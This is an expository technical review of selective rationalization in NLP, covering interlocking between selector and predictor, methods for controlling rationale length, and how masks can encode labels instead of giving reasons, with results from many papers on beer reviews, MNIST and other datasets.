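H_c(Y, Ŷ | Z) = H(Y | Z) + D_KL(P(Y | Z) ‖ P(Ŷ | Z))

The left side is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. The first term on the right is how uncertain the label Y remains once the selected words Z are known. The second is how far the predictor's probabilities are from the correct ones for those words. Training adjusts the selector using only the sum, so words that are excellent evidence for the label can still produce a high error if the predictor hasn't been trained on selections like them.

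After about 100 passes through the data, Liu and colleagues found that the selections before and after one training step differed by about 4%, or roughly two words per review. The rationales then stopped improving, while accuracy on the training data kept rising. On some sets of hotel reviews, the trained predictor was much less accurate with the words people had marked than with the words the selector chose.

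### Keeping the predictor's options open

One kind of remedy exposes the predictor to words outside the current selection. Yu and colleagues add a second predictor during training. It receives the whole text, with each part weighted by its probability of selection, so it doesn't stop receiving the better sentence as soon as the selector stops choosing it. An extra loss term keeps the two predictors' outputs close, and only the original predictor is used after training. On ordinary beer reviews, this raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate. It made almost no difference for appearance, where they saw no severe interlocking. The method also failed in the hardest of the provoked cases, palate after 20 passes.

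Liu and colleagues trained the predictor on completely random selections so that it wouldn't favour particular ones. The model learned nothing useful, because more than 80% of the words in a typical review are irrelevant to the aspect in question. They succeeded with a milder version, which replaced a random 30% or so of the selected words with unselected ones during training, so that the predictor was trained on selections close to the current one. For palate, F1 rose from 51.2 with the original method to 59.9.

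### Training the networks separately

Jain and colleagues avoid joint training. They train an ordinary classifier on the full text and score how important each word is to the classifier, for instance by attention weight. They keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring stretch of text, and train a new predictor on these extracts alone. Because the selections are fixed before this predictor is trained, it can't lock the selector into poor choices, but its mistakes can't be used to improve the selector either.

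Ruggeri and Signorelli (2025), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, found a way to keep that feedback. Their method, GenSPP, is a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection:

1. It creates a population of selectors with random parameters.
2. It freezes each selector and trains a new predictor from scratch on that selector's choices.
3. It scores each selector on its predictor's error and on the length and continuity of its rationales.
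4. It combines the parameters of high-scoring selectors, adds random changes, and repeats the process with the new population.

In the two-sentence example, each selector would get its own predictor. The selector that picks sentence 1 would have a loss of 1, and the one that picks sentence 2 would have a loss of 2. The search would choose the first, because neither selector has to work with a predictor that has adapted to the other. The search also needs no gradient for the selector, so it doesn't need REINFORCE.

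The scoring rule multiplies the scores for prediction and rationale quality, so a selector that is halfway on both beats one with perfect predictions and the worst possible rationales. If the scores were added, the two selectors would tie.

Ruggeri and Signorelli tested GenSPP on artificial strings of letters and on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts in which people marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. On the strings, its rationales reached an F1 of 76.0, against 65.7 for the best competitor. On the posts, they reached 42.6, against 36.2. GenSPP was somewhat worse at classifying the posts, with a label F1 of 69.7, against 73.9 for the best competitor.

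GenSPP selected only 6.5% of the words in the posts, while the other methods selected about 25%. This is partly because it learned to select nothing from harmless posts. That seems sensible, since no word makes a post harmless, but it means the predictor can classify a post as harmless just because the selection is empty.

The method's drawback is its running time. A run on the posts took about 78 minutes, compared with four for the competitors, even though Ruggeri and Signorelli had removed all texts of more than 30 tokens. The average beer review is almost five times that long. Ruggeri and Signorelli left out the beer reviews for other reasons: some of the same data appeared in both the training and test sets, the test sets were small, and only one person had marked each rationale. Those complaints apply to most of the F1 scores in this field, including the beer scores above.

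### Splitting a pretrained model

Yuan and Yu (2025) found in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* that replacing the small recurrent networks with BERT made the rationales worse, even though BERT is a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text. With the original method, F1 for smell fell from 41.8 with a single-layer recurrent network to 32.0 with BERT. By one of their definitions, the model failed on almost half of the test reviews, meaning that it predicted the right label from a rationale that overlapped little with the human marking and consisted largely of punctuation, pronouns and similar words.

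They blame the way BERT processes text. Each of its 12 layers mixes information from the other words into each word's vector. By the last layer, the vectors are so similar that the selector has trouble distinguishing "ruby" from "the".

Their method, PLMR, therefore selects the rationale partway through BERT, using the first seven layers as the selector and the last five as the predictor. Two of the selector's layers discard words in stages, so that irrelevant words stop influencing the rest. During training, the predictor also predicts from the full text, and a loss term pushes the prediction from the rationale to be at least as good.

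PLMR reached F1 scores of 56.8 for appearance, 64.0 for smell and 50.2 for palate on beer reviews with their natural correlations, at a selection rate of 10%. The best earlier method with BERT reached 39.0, 49.1 and 38.1. Without the loss term that compares the two predictions, PLMR still scored 55.0, 59.5 and 47.1, so most of the gain came from the new selector.

After several layers of BERT, the vector for a selected word already contains information about the words around it, including those that the selector then discards. If the layers after the split work from these vectors, the predictor receives information from more than the highlighted words. This weakens the main guarantee of a select-then-predict model, which is that the prediction depends only on the selected words.

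### Learning from a stronger model

Dai and Goebel observe that this "chicken and egg" problem affects small networks most. Their method, REKD, first trains a large model to select and predict in the usual way. A small model then learns from both the same labels and the large model. One loss term grows with the difference between the two models' selection probabilities for each word, and another with the difference between their predictions.

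Dai and Goebel use Gumbel-Softmax instead of REINFORCE, and it has become standard in the field. It adds random noise to the selector's scores and turns them into values between 0 and 1 that gradients can pass through. The temperature setting controls how close these values are to 0 or 1. They lower it from 5 to 0.1 during training, so the small model first learns roughly which words the large one tends to select and later copies its definite choices.

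On IMDB film reviews, with about 10% of the tokens selected, REKD raised the accuracy of BERT Mini, the smallest model, from 86.3% to 89.2% and that of BERT Small from 88.1% to 90.6%. Both results were better than those of the same models trained on the full text without a teacher, which reached 87.7% and 88.9%.

These figures measure only how well the small models predict. Dai and Goebel did not compare the rationales with human annotations because they don't regard those as an objective standard. But the cases where interlocking was deliberately induced show that a model can keep much of its accuracy while selecting the wrong sentence. The large model in REKD learned through the same joint training that causes interlocking. If it settled on poor evidence, the small model would learn to select that evidence too.

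## Ways of setting how much text is selected

The length of a rationale depends on how the designer balances the prediction loss against the sparsity penalty, so training a selector and a predictor together does not show how long a rationale should be. The prediction loss does little to discourage selecting extra words, while the sparsity penalty pushes the selector to leave out as many as possible.

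Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, tried penalising only selections longer than a target length and learning that target during training. Training raised the target until the penalty disappeared, and the model ended up selecting 99% of the sentences in film reviews and 98% of those in FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against documents.

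Designers therefore set the length themselves, usually in one of four ways:

| Method | What the designer sets | What happens if the selection is too short |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | The penalty for each selected word | Nothing, unless the prediction suffers |
| Lagrange multiplier | The share of the text to select | The price per word falls |
| Prior | A default probability of selection | The penalty rises |
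| Hard budget | The number of words | The selector adds the next-highest-scoring words |

### A fixed price per word

With the fixed penalty weight that Lei and colleagues used, the designer learns how long the rationales are only after training, because their length also depends on how much each word improves the prediction. To get a particular length, the designer has to use trial and error, training models with several weights and keeping one whose rationales are about the right length. Paranjape and colleagues searched weights from 0.0001 to 1 for their version of this method.

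### A target rate

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, let the designer state the selection rate directly. They use a Lagrange multiplier, which is a price that training adjusts until a constraint holds:

max over λ, min over both networks: prediction loss + λ(R − r)

Here R is the share of the text that the selector is expected to keep, and r is the target. The networks minimise the total, while λ is adjusted to maximise it. If the selector keeps 20% of the words and the target is 13%, R − r is positive, so λ rises and the penalty for keeping each word increases. If the selector keeps only 5%, λ falls. λ can even become negative, which would reward the selector for keeping more.

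When Bastings and colleagues tried this with the on/off digits of Lei and colleagues, training became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected. It worked with a different kind of mask, in which each word's value is a HardKuma variable. The selector outputs two positive numbers for each word, a and b, and the mask value comes from three steps:

1. Draw a number k between 0 and 1 from the Kumaraswamy distribution, whose shape depends on a and b. The probability that the draw is at most k is F(k) = 1 − (1 − k^a)^b. A draw can be very close to 0 or 1 but never exactly equal to either.
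2. Stretch the range from (0, 1) to, for example, (−0.1, 1.1), by computing t = 1.2k − 0.1.
3. Clip the result, so that anything below 0 becomes exactly 0 and anything above 1 becomes exactly 1.

The clipping gives the variable a real chance of being exactly 0, and this chance has a simple formula. The mask value is 0 whenever t is at most 0, which means that k is at most 0.1/1.2, or about 0.083. Therefore

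P(0) = F(0.083) = 1 − (1 − 0.083^a)^b

With a = b = 0.5, the probability that a word's value is zero is 1 − √(1 − √0.083), or about 0.157. The value is non-zero with a probability of about 0.843, so the word adds 0.843 to the expected number of selected words. Adding up these contributions gives the expected length of the rationale without sampling any masks. If all 145 words of an average beer review had the same a and b, the expected length would be about 122 words, far above the 19 or so that a 13% target allows. The expected number of switches between selected and unselected words has a similar formula, so the continuity penalty needs no sampling either.

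The predictor still needs an actual mask, and the HardKuma variable removes the need for REINFORCE. To draw k, the program picks u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a). With a = b = 0.5 and u = 0.5, k is 0.5625 and the mask value is 0.575. All the randomness is in u, which doesn't depend on the selector. For a fixed u, a small change in a or b changes the mask value slightly, and the training algorithm can calculate how that affects the loss. Values clipped to 0 or 1 don't change, but the expected length does, so the penalty can still bring a word back from 0.

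With a mask value of 0.575, the predictor receives a word's vector at 57.5% of its normal size. When a = b = 0.5, the chance of a value strictly between 0 and 1 is about 64%. Training can make such values rarer, but they can still occur afterwards, because the model then uses the most likely of three cases (0, 1 or in between) for each word. The length penalty counts a partly selected word as a whole one, so scaling a word down doesn't shorten the rationale. But plain highlighting doesn't show whether the predictor received a word at full size.

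On beer reviews, HardKuma reached a precision of 98.1% for look, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, selecting 13%, 7% and 7% of the words. Bastings and colleagues also reimplemented the method of Lei and colleagues, which reached 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% when selecting the same percentages of words. The improvement for palate is large, but HardKuma differs in both its mask and how it controls length, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The comparison also used the same lenient test as the original experiment.

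More recent work often uses a simpler target. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, describe the most widely used penalty as

λ1 · |selected share − s| + λ2 · (number of switches)

where s is the target share. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) also pushes the selected share towards a preset level s. The price λ1 stays fixed, but the absolute value makes a selection that is five points too short cost as much as one that is five points too long. The control is soft but fairly accurate. When Liu and colleagues trained the original model of Lei and colleagues with this penalty and aimed for about 15%, it selected between 14.7% and 15.3% of the words on four datasets.

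### A prior probability of selection

Paranjape and colleagues derive their penalty from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data. Given an input X, a label Y and a compressed version Z, the aim is to minimise

I(X, Z) − β · I(Z, Y)

In rationale extraction, Z is the selected text, and the mutual information I(X, Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about the input X. Z should contain little information about X but as much as possible about the label.

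Neither term is practical to compute directly, so Paranjape and colleagues minimise a bound. Their model selects whole sentences, and the selector gives each sentence j a probability θ_j of selection. The designer sets a prior π, the probability that a sentence would have if the selector knew nothing about the text. The training loss is then

prediction loss + β · Σ KL(θ_j ‖ π)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single yes-or-no choice,

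KL(θ ‖ π) = θ ln(θ/π) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

With π = 0.1, the penalties in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) are:

| Selection probability θ | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 2.30 |

A fixed penalty per selected sentence is lowest at a selection probability of 0. The prior's penalty is lowest at 0.1 and rises on both sides, so it also discourages the selector from selecting too little. However, it rises much less toward 0 than toward 1. In a text of ten sentences, the penalty is 1.05 nats if the selector rules out all ten, 3.25 if it definitely selects one and rules out the other nine, and 5.45 if it definitely selects two and rules out the rest. Once the probabilities are all near 0 or 1, each further selected sentence adds ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 nats, and the prior works much like a fixed penalty. It differs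 mainly by pushing probabilities away from certainty, which keeps the probability of an apparently useless sentence closer to 0.1 than to 0.

The information bottleneck does not by itself determine how much text to select. Paranjape and colleagues point out that its KL term only makes the mask less dependent on the input. A mask that always selects the entire text satisfies this term, because it is the same for every input. They prevent this by fixing π at a low value. When they let training adjust π instead, the model selected 98% of the sentences in film reviews and 96% in FEVER. Adding a term that penalised high values of π reduced these shares to 45% and 14%, but the designer then had to choose the weight of that term.

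### What the prior improved

To compare ways of training, Paranjape and colleagues built several models on BERT. One had no length penalty, and another had a fixed penalty. A third, which they call controlled, applied the penalty only to selections above the target. The fourth used the prior. The film review column below gives the F1 score for predicting the label, and the beer column gives the F1 score for agreement with the words people had marked.

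| Training | Film reviews, label F1 | Beer reviews, agreement F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, no selection | 91.0 | 38.4 |
| No length penalty | 78.2 | 48.2 |
| Fixed price | 78.6 | 28.6 |
| Controlled price | 81.8 | 49.3 |
| Prior | 84.0 | 53.1 |

At test time, all four selecting models kept the top 40% of sentences in film reviews and the top 20% in beer reviews, ranked by selection probability. The differences between the models therefore come from training, which affects how well the selector ranks sentences and how well the predictor handles extracts of that length. The model with no penalty was probably at a disadvantage with short extracts, because it could select most of the text during training but had to predict from less than half at test time.

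On beer reviews, the fixed sparsity penalty lowered agreement with annotators from 48.2 to 28.6, which is worse than the 38.4 for treating the whole review as the rationale. Its prediction error was slightly lower than with no penalty (0.017 against 0.018), so a designer watching only the predictions would have missed the problem. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, it lowered both label F1 (from 43.0 to 38.9) and agreement (from 6.1 to 3.4). These results contradict Paranjape and colleagues' claim that methods with a sparsity penalty consistently beat the one without. On FEVER, though, the fixed penalty raised agreement from 35.7 to 40.9, so it can evidently help or hurt, depending on the task.

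Most of the recovery on beer reviews came from adding a target. The controlled penalty raised agreement by 20.7 points over the fixed penalty, and replacing it with the prior added another 3.8. On film reviews, the same two changes raised label F1 by 3.2 and 2.2 points. The prior was better at reaching its target, however, because the controlled penalty limits how much the selector keeps but doesn't stop it from keeping less. With a target of 20% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about long articles, the selector with the controlled penalty kept 4% of the sentences during sampling, while the one with the prior kept 22%.

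Even the best of these models agreed poorly with the annotators on film reviews. The model with the prior reached an agreement F1 of 27.5, lower than the 35.1 obtained by treating the whole review as the rationale.

### A hard budget

The most direct way to set the length is to fix the number of words, k. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) do this in *Learning to Explain* with a method called L2X, which explains an existing classifier by looking for the k words that have the highest mutual information with the classifier's output. Because the classifier already exists, L2X is not a select-then-predict model, but later models have borrowed its way of selecting words. Chen and colleagues consider the choice of k "best left in the hands of the user".

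During training, L2X scores every word and draws a word k times, favoring words with higher scores. It counts repeated words once, so with k = 3, drawing "ruby", "ruby" and "amber" selects two words. It makes each draw with Gumbel-Softmax and takes each word's highest value over the k draws. After training, it selects the k words with the highest scores.

Chen and colleagues set k to 10 for film reviews that averaged 231 words, so they kept about 4% of the text. Given only those ten words, the classifier chose the same label as it had for the full review about 91% of the time. With a different classifier, they selected one whole sentence per review, and the labels matched about 85% of the time. Sentences in these reviews average more than 20 words, so the longer selection matched less often, though the change of classifier may be partly responsible.

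The method doesn't help users choose k, which *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) notes is often unknown beforehand. The paper's workaround is to add up the selections from every possible k, so that features selected under more budgets get higher scores. This ranks the features, but someone still has to choose a cutoff.

Shen and colleagues adapted L2X's sampling method for LimitedInk, a select-then-predict model they built to study how rationale length affects readers. Because the sampling can return fewer than k words, they added a penalty equal to the distance between the mask's values, sorted from lowest to highest, and an ideal list of zeros followed by k ones. For example, suppose k = 1 and a four-word text has the mask values 0.1, 0.7, 0 and 0.2. The sorted values are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the ideal list is 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the distance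 is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. The penalty is smallest when exactly k words are fully selected and the rest fully excluded.

### Budgets that vary with the input

A single budget sets the same limit for a review with one clear verdict and a review with mixed opinions. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) instead chooses a length for each text. Its rationales were shorter on average than fixed-length ones and about as sufficient. In most cases they were also more comprehensive, even though removing fewer words would normally change the prediction less.

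Tree-of-Evidence, a method for medical data, adds evidence piece by piece and can stop before it has used its whole budget. Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-of-Evidence*, tested it on models that predict, for example, whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. The evidence comes in units. Each is either one hour of vital signs and laboratory results, or a chunk of about three sentences from a radiology report. They first train the predictors on all the evidence and freeze them, then train selectors to rank the units. For each patient, the method then runs a search:

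1. It starts with no evidence.
2. It forms new sets by adding one unit to each set it has kept so far.
3. It scores the new sets and keeps the best eight.
4. It stops when a set reproduces the full model's prediction closely enough, or when it reaches the limit.

The score adds the model's confidence in its original prediction to a measure of how close the new probability is to the original one, then subtracts a sparsity penalty of 0.05 for each unit. Nnamdi and colleagues report that this penalty has no effect at a fixed budget. All the sets at a given step have the same number of units, so the penalty lowers every score equally. The limit and the stopping rule determine the length.

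Nnamdi and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. For deaths in hospital, AUROC was 0.806 for the full model, 0.783 with one unit of evidence, 0.800 with five and 0.803 with ten. The predicted risk differed from the full model's by an average of 9.6 percentage points with one unit and 4.0 with five. These are small losses, but the model also always uses findings from the latest chest X-ray and electrocardiogram, which don't count as units.

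Letting the length vary also helped flag wrong predictions, because long searches were more common among them. Among patients whom the model predicted would die, the search reached its limit of ten units for 30.2% of the wrong predictions but only 7.2% of the correct ones. In data on intensive care deaths from 208 other hospitals, the figures were 7.3% and 0.3%. A method that always returns the same number of units can't provide this warning. The warning is weak, though, because most wrong predictions didn't trigger it.

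### The trade-off between length and accuracy

If accuracy were the only criterion, designers would usually choose longer rationales. Bastings and colleagues compared rationales of different lengths on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences labelled in five classes from very negative to very positive. Their model came close to the accuracy of a full-text model only when it kept about 40% of the words, classifying 45.8% of the test sentences correctly, against 47.4% for the full text. As they lowered the selection rate, a large portion of the words the model dropped were neutral in sentiment, which is desirable.

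Shen and colleagues trained LimitedInk to select 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the text and kept the most accurate version for each of five datasets. The best length was 50% for three datasets, 40% for FEVER and 30% for BoolQ. On film reviews, the 50% version reached a label F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for the model with Paranjape and colleagues' prior. Part of this advantage may come from the extra text, since the model with the prior was given only 40%.

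The rationale length that gives the best accuracy can also differ from the length that best agrees with annotators. When Paranjape and colleagues raised π on FEVER, the model predicted better, but its rationales matched the annotators' less well because the annotators had marked only a little text.

Shortening the text does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Paranjape and colleagues trained and tested a model on only the passages that people had marked in film reviews, and its label F1 was 97.0, compared with 91.0 for full reviews. The annotators knew each review's label when they chose the passages, so their choices partly reveal the label. Still, much of the accuracy lost with short rationales is probably due to selectors that miss the best evidence.

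The prediction loss is also a poor guide to whether a rationale is complete, because a second sign of the same opinion barely improves the prediction. Liu and colleagues measured this on beer reviews by replacing some of the words that people had marked with random words from the rest of the review. Once more than 60% of the marked words were present, adding more of them improved accuracy and the loss more slowly. When a selector has found most of a rationale, finding the rest therefore lowers the loss only a little, and even a small penalty per word can outweigh that improvement.

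### Where the target comes from

Training doesn't supply a target, so researchers often take one from human annotations. Paranjape and colleagues suggest setting π to 0.1 if people marked 10% of the text. They tried values from 0.05 to 0.50 and tuned their models for agreement with human rationales. Liu and colleagues aimed for 15% because the human rationales in their datasets cover roughly 10% to 20% of the text.

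This weakens the claim that these models learn rationales without supervision. The selector isn't told which words to pick in a given review, but the designer learns from the human annotations how many words it should pick, and this improves the results. For appearance, people marked about 18% of the average beer review. A selector that keeps 10% can find at most 10/18 of the marked words, so its F1 can't exceed 71 even if every word it picks is correct. At 15%, the ceiling is 91. A researcher who hadn't seen the annotations might easily have chosen 5% or 30%, and would have reported a lower score for the same method.

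For the beer reviews, Paranjape and colleagues had human rationales only for the test set, so they tuned their models on the same annotations they used for scoring. The agreement scores of 28.6 to 53.1 are therefore probably higher than the same methods would get on new reviews. For the same reason, they can't show whether any of the methods would find a suitable length for a task that nobody has annotated.

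## How a short selection can signal the answer without giving a reason

A selector can meet its target length and still return words that explain nothing. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives a simple example. Suppose a selector has learned to tell negative reviews from positive ones, and it picks the first word of each negative review and the last word of each positive one. The predictor learns to output "negative" when it receives a first word and "positive" when it receives a last word, so it is right whenever the selector is right. The rationale is one word long and sufficient for the prediction, but a reader who sees "The" highlighted in a negative review learns nothing about why the model called it negative.

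This is a counterexample to premise 2, that a sufficient selection contains the model's reasons. The paper calls the failure degeneration, and Jacovi and Goldberg call such rationales Trojan explanations. Label encoding is a more descriptive name, because the selector signals the label through which words or positions it picks, not through what the words mean.

The toy case works only if the predictor can tell where in the review a selected word stood. Many recent versions of the model make this possible by replacing each unselected word with a vector of zeros or a special marker. The predictor of Lei and colleagues processes only the selected words, so it can't tell where they stood. But the selector can still signal the answer through its choice of words. Almost every review contains both a full stop and a comma, so the selector could pick a full stop from positive reviews and a comma from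 negative ones. It could also signal the answer by varying the number of words it picks.

### How much a mask can carry

A label with two equally likely values carries one bit of information. A selector that picks one word out of 100 has 100 possible masks, so its choice can carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If it picks ten words, there are about 17 trillion possible masks.

| What the selector can choose | Possible masks | Bits |
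|---|---|---|
| Either nothing or one particular word | 2 | 1 |
| One six-word phrase from 60 words | 55 | 5.8 |
| One word from 100 | 100 | 6.6 |
| Ten words from 100 | 17 trillion | 44 |

No practical length limit is therefore tight enough to prevent a mask from encoding a two-way label. The continuity penalty doesn't prevent this either, since a single phrase can start in many places. These figures are upper limits on what a mask could signal, and a trained model may signal much less or nothing.

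### Why the penalty favours codes

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a sparsity penalty can make the best solution a code, in which the choice of features signals the answer. They studied methods that train a selector and a predictor together, including L2X and INVASE, a similar method that penalizes the number of selected features (elements of the input, such as words or pixels).

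Their first lemma has three main conditions:

- the input determines the label with certainty
- there are no more classes than features
- the penalty rises with every selected feature

Under these conditions, the best solution selects at most one feature from each input. In the proof, the selector classifies the input itself and selects a single feature whose position encodes the class. This is possible because there are at least as many positions as classes. The predictor then recovers the class from the position. Its predictions are perfect, so selecting more features would only increase the penalty.

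Without a penalty, this code and a selection of all the relevant words would score equally well, because both allow perfect predictions. Any penalty gives the code the better score. With the weights from the earlier beer example, the penalty for the six-word phrase about colour is 0.0030. The penalty for a single word is 0.0015 in the middle of the review and 0.0009 at either end, where it causes only one switch. Raising the penalty to get shorter rationales widens the gap between the code and the full phrase.

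The selected feature can still be meaningful under the lemma. If one word really determined the label of every review, a selection that gave the real reason for the label would be just as short. The lemma also describes the best possible solution, which training may never reach. And reviews don't determine their ratings with certainty, since two people could write much the same text and give different scores.

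Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to uncertain labels by letting each mask stand for a set of class probabilities. In a 100-word text, a selector that picks at most one word has 101 possible masks, enough to encode the probability of a positive label for the predictor to the nearest percentage point, from 0% to 100%.

Their second lemma concerns features that only determine which other features matter. In their example, a patient with chest pain has a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury. If the result is abnormal, the risk of death depends on images of the heart. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector with access to the troponin result can use it to choose between the heart images and the X-ray. The type of image is then enough to determine which rule the predictor should apply, so the predictor doesn't need the troponin result, and the penalty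 favors leaving it out. For a patient with a normal result, a doctor reading the rationale would see the X-ray but not the test result that made it relevant.

The proof assumes that the label follows a decision tree in which each branch ends in a different set of features. The selected features can then be real evidence, unlike the first and last words of a review, but the rationale still omits part of the reason.

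Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eleven random numbers, where the eleventh determined which of the others produced the label. The jointly trained methods selected the eleventh number in only 24% to 62% of cases, although according to the lemma they would never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect training and, for L2X, to budgets that were larger than necessary.

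### Ten digits from one pixel

The clearest demonstration of a code uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each an image of 784 pixels. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X's selector together with a new predictor, using budgets from 1 to 200 pixels. They then kept the smallest budget whose accuracy was within 5% of the 97.8% reached by a classifier trained on whole images.

The model classified 96.0% of the digits correctly from a single selected pixel. No one could tell a 3 from an 8 by looking at one pixel, but the selector had already recognised the digit and signalled it through the pixel's position. That position can carry 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits requires only 3.3 bits.

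Here, choosing the smallest selection that kept accuracy acceptable produced a code for the answer, even though it seems a sensible way to find a concise explanation. Neither the accuracy nor the length showed the problem. A person who looked at the highlighted pixels would have noticed it, but codes in text can be harder to spot.

### Codes in text

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports a mild case in beer reviews. The researchers trained a classifier on the full text and gave its predicted label to the selector as an extra input. They expected this to improve accuracy but warned that a selector that already has the label needs only to pass it on. When the model kept 10% of the words, the extra input raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1%, almost as high as with the full text, but lowered precision against the human annotations from 86.1% to 68.4%. One resulting rationale for a negative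 review was ". looks", "no" and "no". Adding a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words brought precision back to 85.7%.

The paper also describes a case in the original model of Lei and colleagues, whose selector doesn't receive a label. The researchers trained it on sentences about appearance only and penalised rationales with more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. The selector tended to pick colour words. It picked "dark-brown/black color" from a positive review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Most descriptions of a beer's appearance begin with its colour, so the researchers suspect that the selector had divided the colour words into one group for positive reviews and another for negative ones. Accuracy on new reviews was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% with the full text.

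That reading is plausible but unproven, because beer drinkers may really prefer some colours. If it is right, this code is more troubling than one made of punctuation, because "dark-brown/black color" looks like a reason for a rating of appearance. A test that counts any word from the right sentence as correct would score the whole phrase as correct.

To measure how common such signals are, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decisions from its masks alone, without the words. If the masks contained no information about the decisions, this classifier would do no better than chance. They tested the models of Lei and colleagues and of Bastings and colleagues, which use joint training, and the method of Jain and colleagues, which trains the two networks separately. The table gives the percentage of decisions that the classifier predicted correctly, with a dash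 where training failed.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

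The masks clearly contain some information about the decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that this does not prove that the predictor uses that information, only that there is no guarantee that the predictor ignores it. A mask can be informative even if it wasn't chosen to signal the answer. For example, unhappy customers may write longer reviews or put their verdict in the first sentence.

The last column gives a rough idea of how much masks reveal about the answer when the selector hasn't learned to signal it, since Jain and colleagues' selector has no predictor to adapt to during training. For IMDB, its masks reveal far less than those of Lei and colleagues (54.2% against 69.1%), which suggests that joint training adds a real signal. For product reviews the two are close, and for clinical trials the order is reversed. The comparison is loose because the methods also choose words differently.

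Jacovi and Goldberg also tried to predict decisions from simple counts of the punctuation, capital letters and words in each rationale. For Lei and colleagues' model on IMDB, counts from the rationales predicted 57.8% of decisions, compared with 51.2% for counts from the full reviews. It is odd that these counts become more informative when most of a review is discarded, but a code would explain the increase. Neither experiment came close to recovering every decision, so label encoding in these datasets is probably partial and accompanies real evidence, unlike the complete code in the digit experiment.

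### How training can create a code from clean data

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* argues that such codes can arise even in a dataset where punctuation has nothing to do with the label, because the predictor receives only what the selector picks, which is not a fair sample of the dataset.

Suppose every review contains a full stop, so full stops carry no information about the label. Early in training, the selector happens to pick a full stop from 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones. With equal numbers of each, 55% of the full stops that reach the predictor come from positive reviews, so the predictor learns to treat a full stop as slight evidence for "positive". Picking full stops from positive reviews now lowers the loss, so the selector does it more often, and the evidence becomes stronger. The full stop indicates the label only because of how the selector chooses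 it. The paper shows a positive review from which a trained selector picked only ".", and the predictor got the label right. The researchers describe this example as cherry-picked.

In another experiment, on reviews of beer aroma, they trained a selector only on the length and continuity penalties, so it picked about 10% of each review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these random selections still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to that of a predictor trained on the full text. The full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate on the same selections. The researchers concluded that the selections contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned to rely on meaningless patterns.

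The 58% may underestimate the sentiment in the selections, because the full-text predictor had never been trained on fragments. But the first predictor also did poorly on new reviews, which supports the researchers' conclusion. This looks more like memorising the training data than a code, since a selector whose choices don't depend on the label can't signal it. The danger is that if a predictor can fit almost any selection, its training loss gives the selector very little information about which words are real evidence.

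The researchers then looked for meaningless patterns in trained models by adding an attacker, a network that picks words from each review to make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a positive sign, the attacker can pick full stops from negative reviews. The attacker succeeded very often against the standard model. However, a review that criticises a beer's smell may praise its taste, so the attacker may sometimes have found real praise instead of a meaningless pattern.

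Their remedy, A2I, trains the predictor to give both labels equal probability when it receives the attacker's words. This reduced the attacker's success rate to about 50%. Agreement with human annotators, measured by F1, improved in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. The largest gain was for appearance, where F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8. Each text experiment used a single random seed, so the smallest gains may be due to chance.

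### A predictor trained on random masks

A more direct remedy is to stop the predictor from learning the selector's code. In REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on random masks that keep each feature with a probability of one half. These masks are independent of the label, so the predictor can learn only from the features themselves. The selector then learns, under the usual sparsity penalty, to pick features that help this predictor predict the label. If the selector picked the first word of every negative review, the predictor would treat that word as it would in any other review.

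EVAL-X uses the same idea to test other methods. It is a separate predictor, also trained on random masks, that receives another model's selections. If the model's own predictor does well with those selections and EVAL-X does badly, the selections probably encode the answer. Jethani and colleagues compared four methods on the digits. BASE-X is the fairest comparison because it is a version of REAL-X with joint training.

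| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

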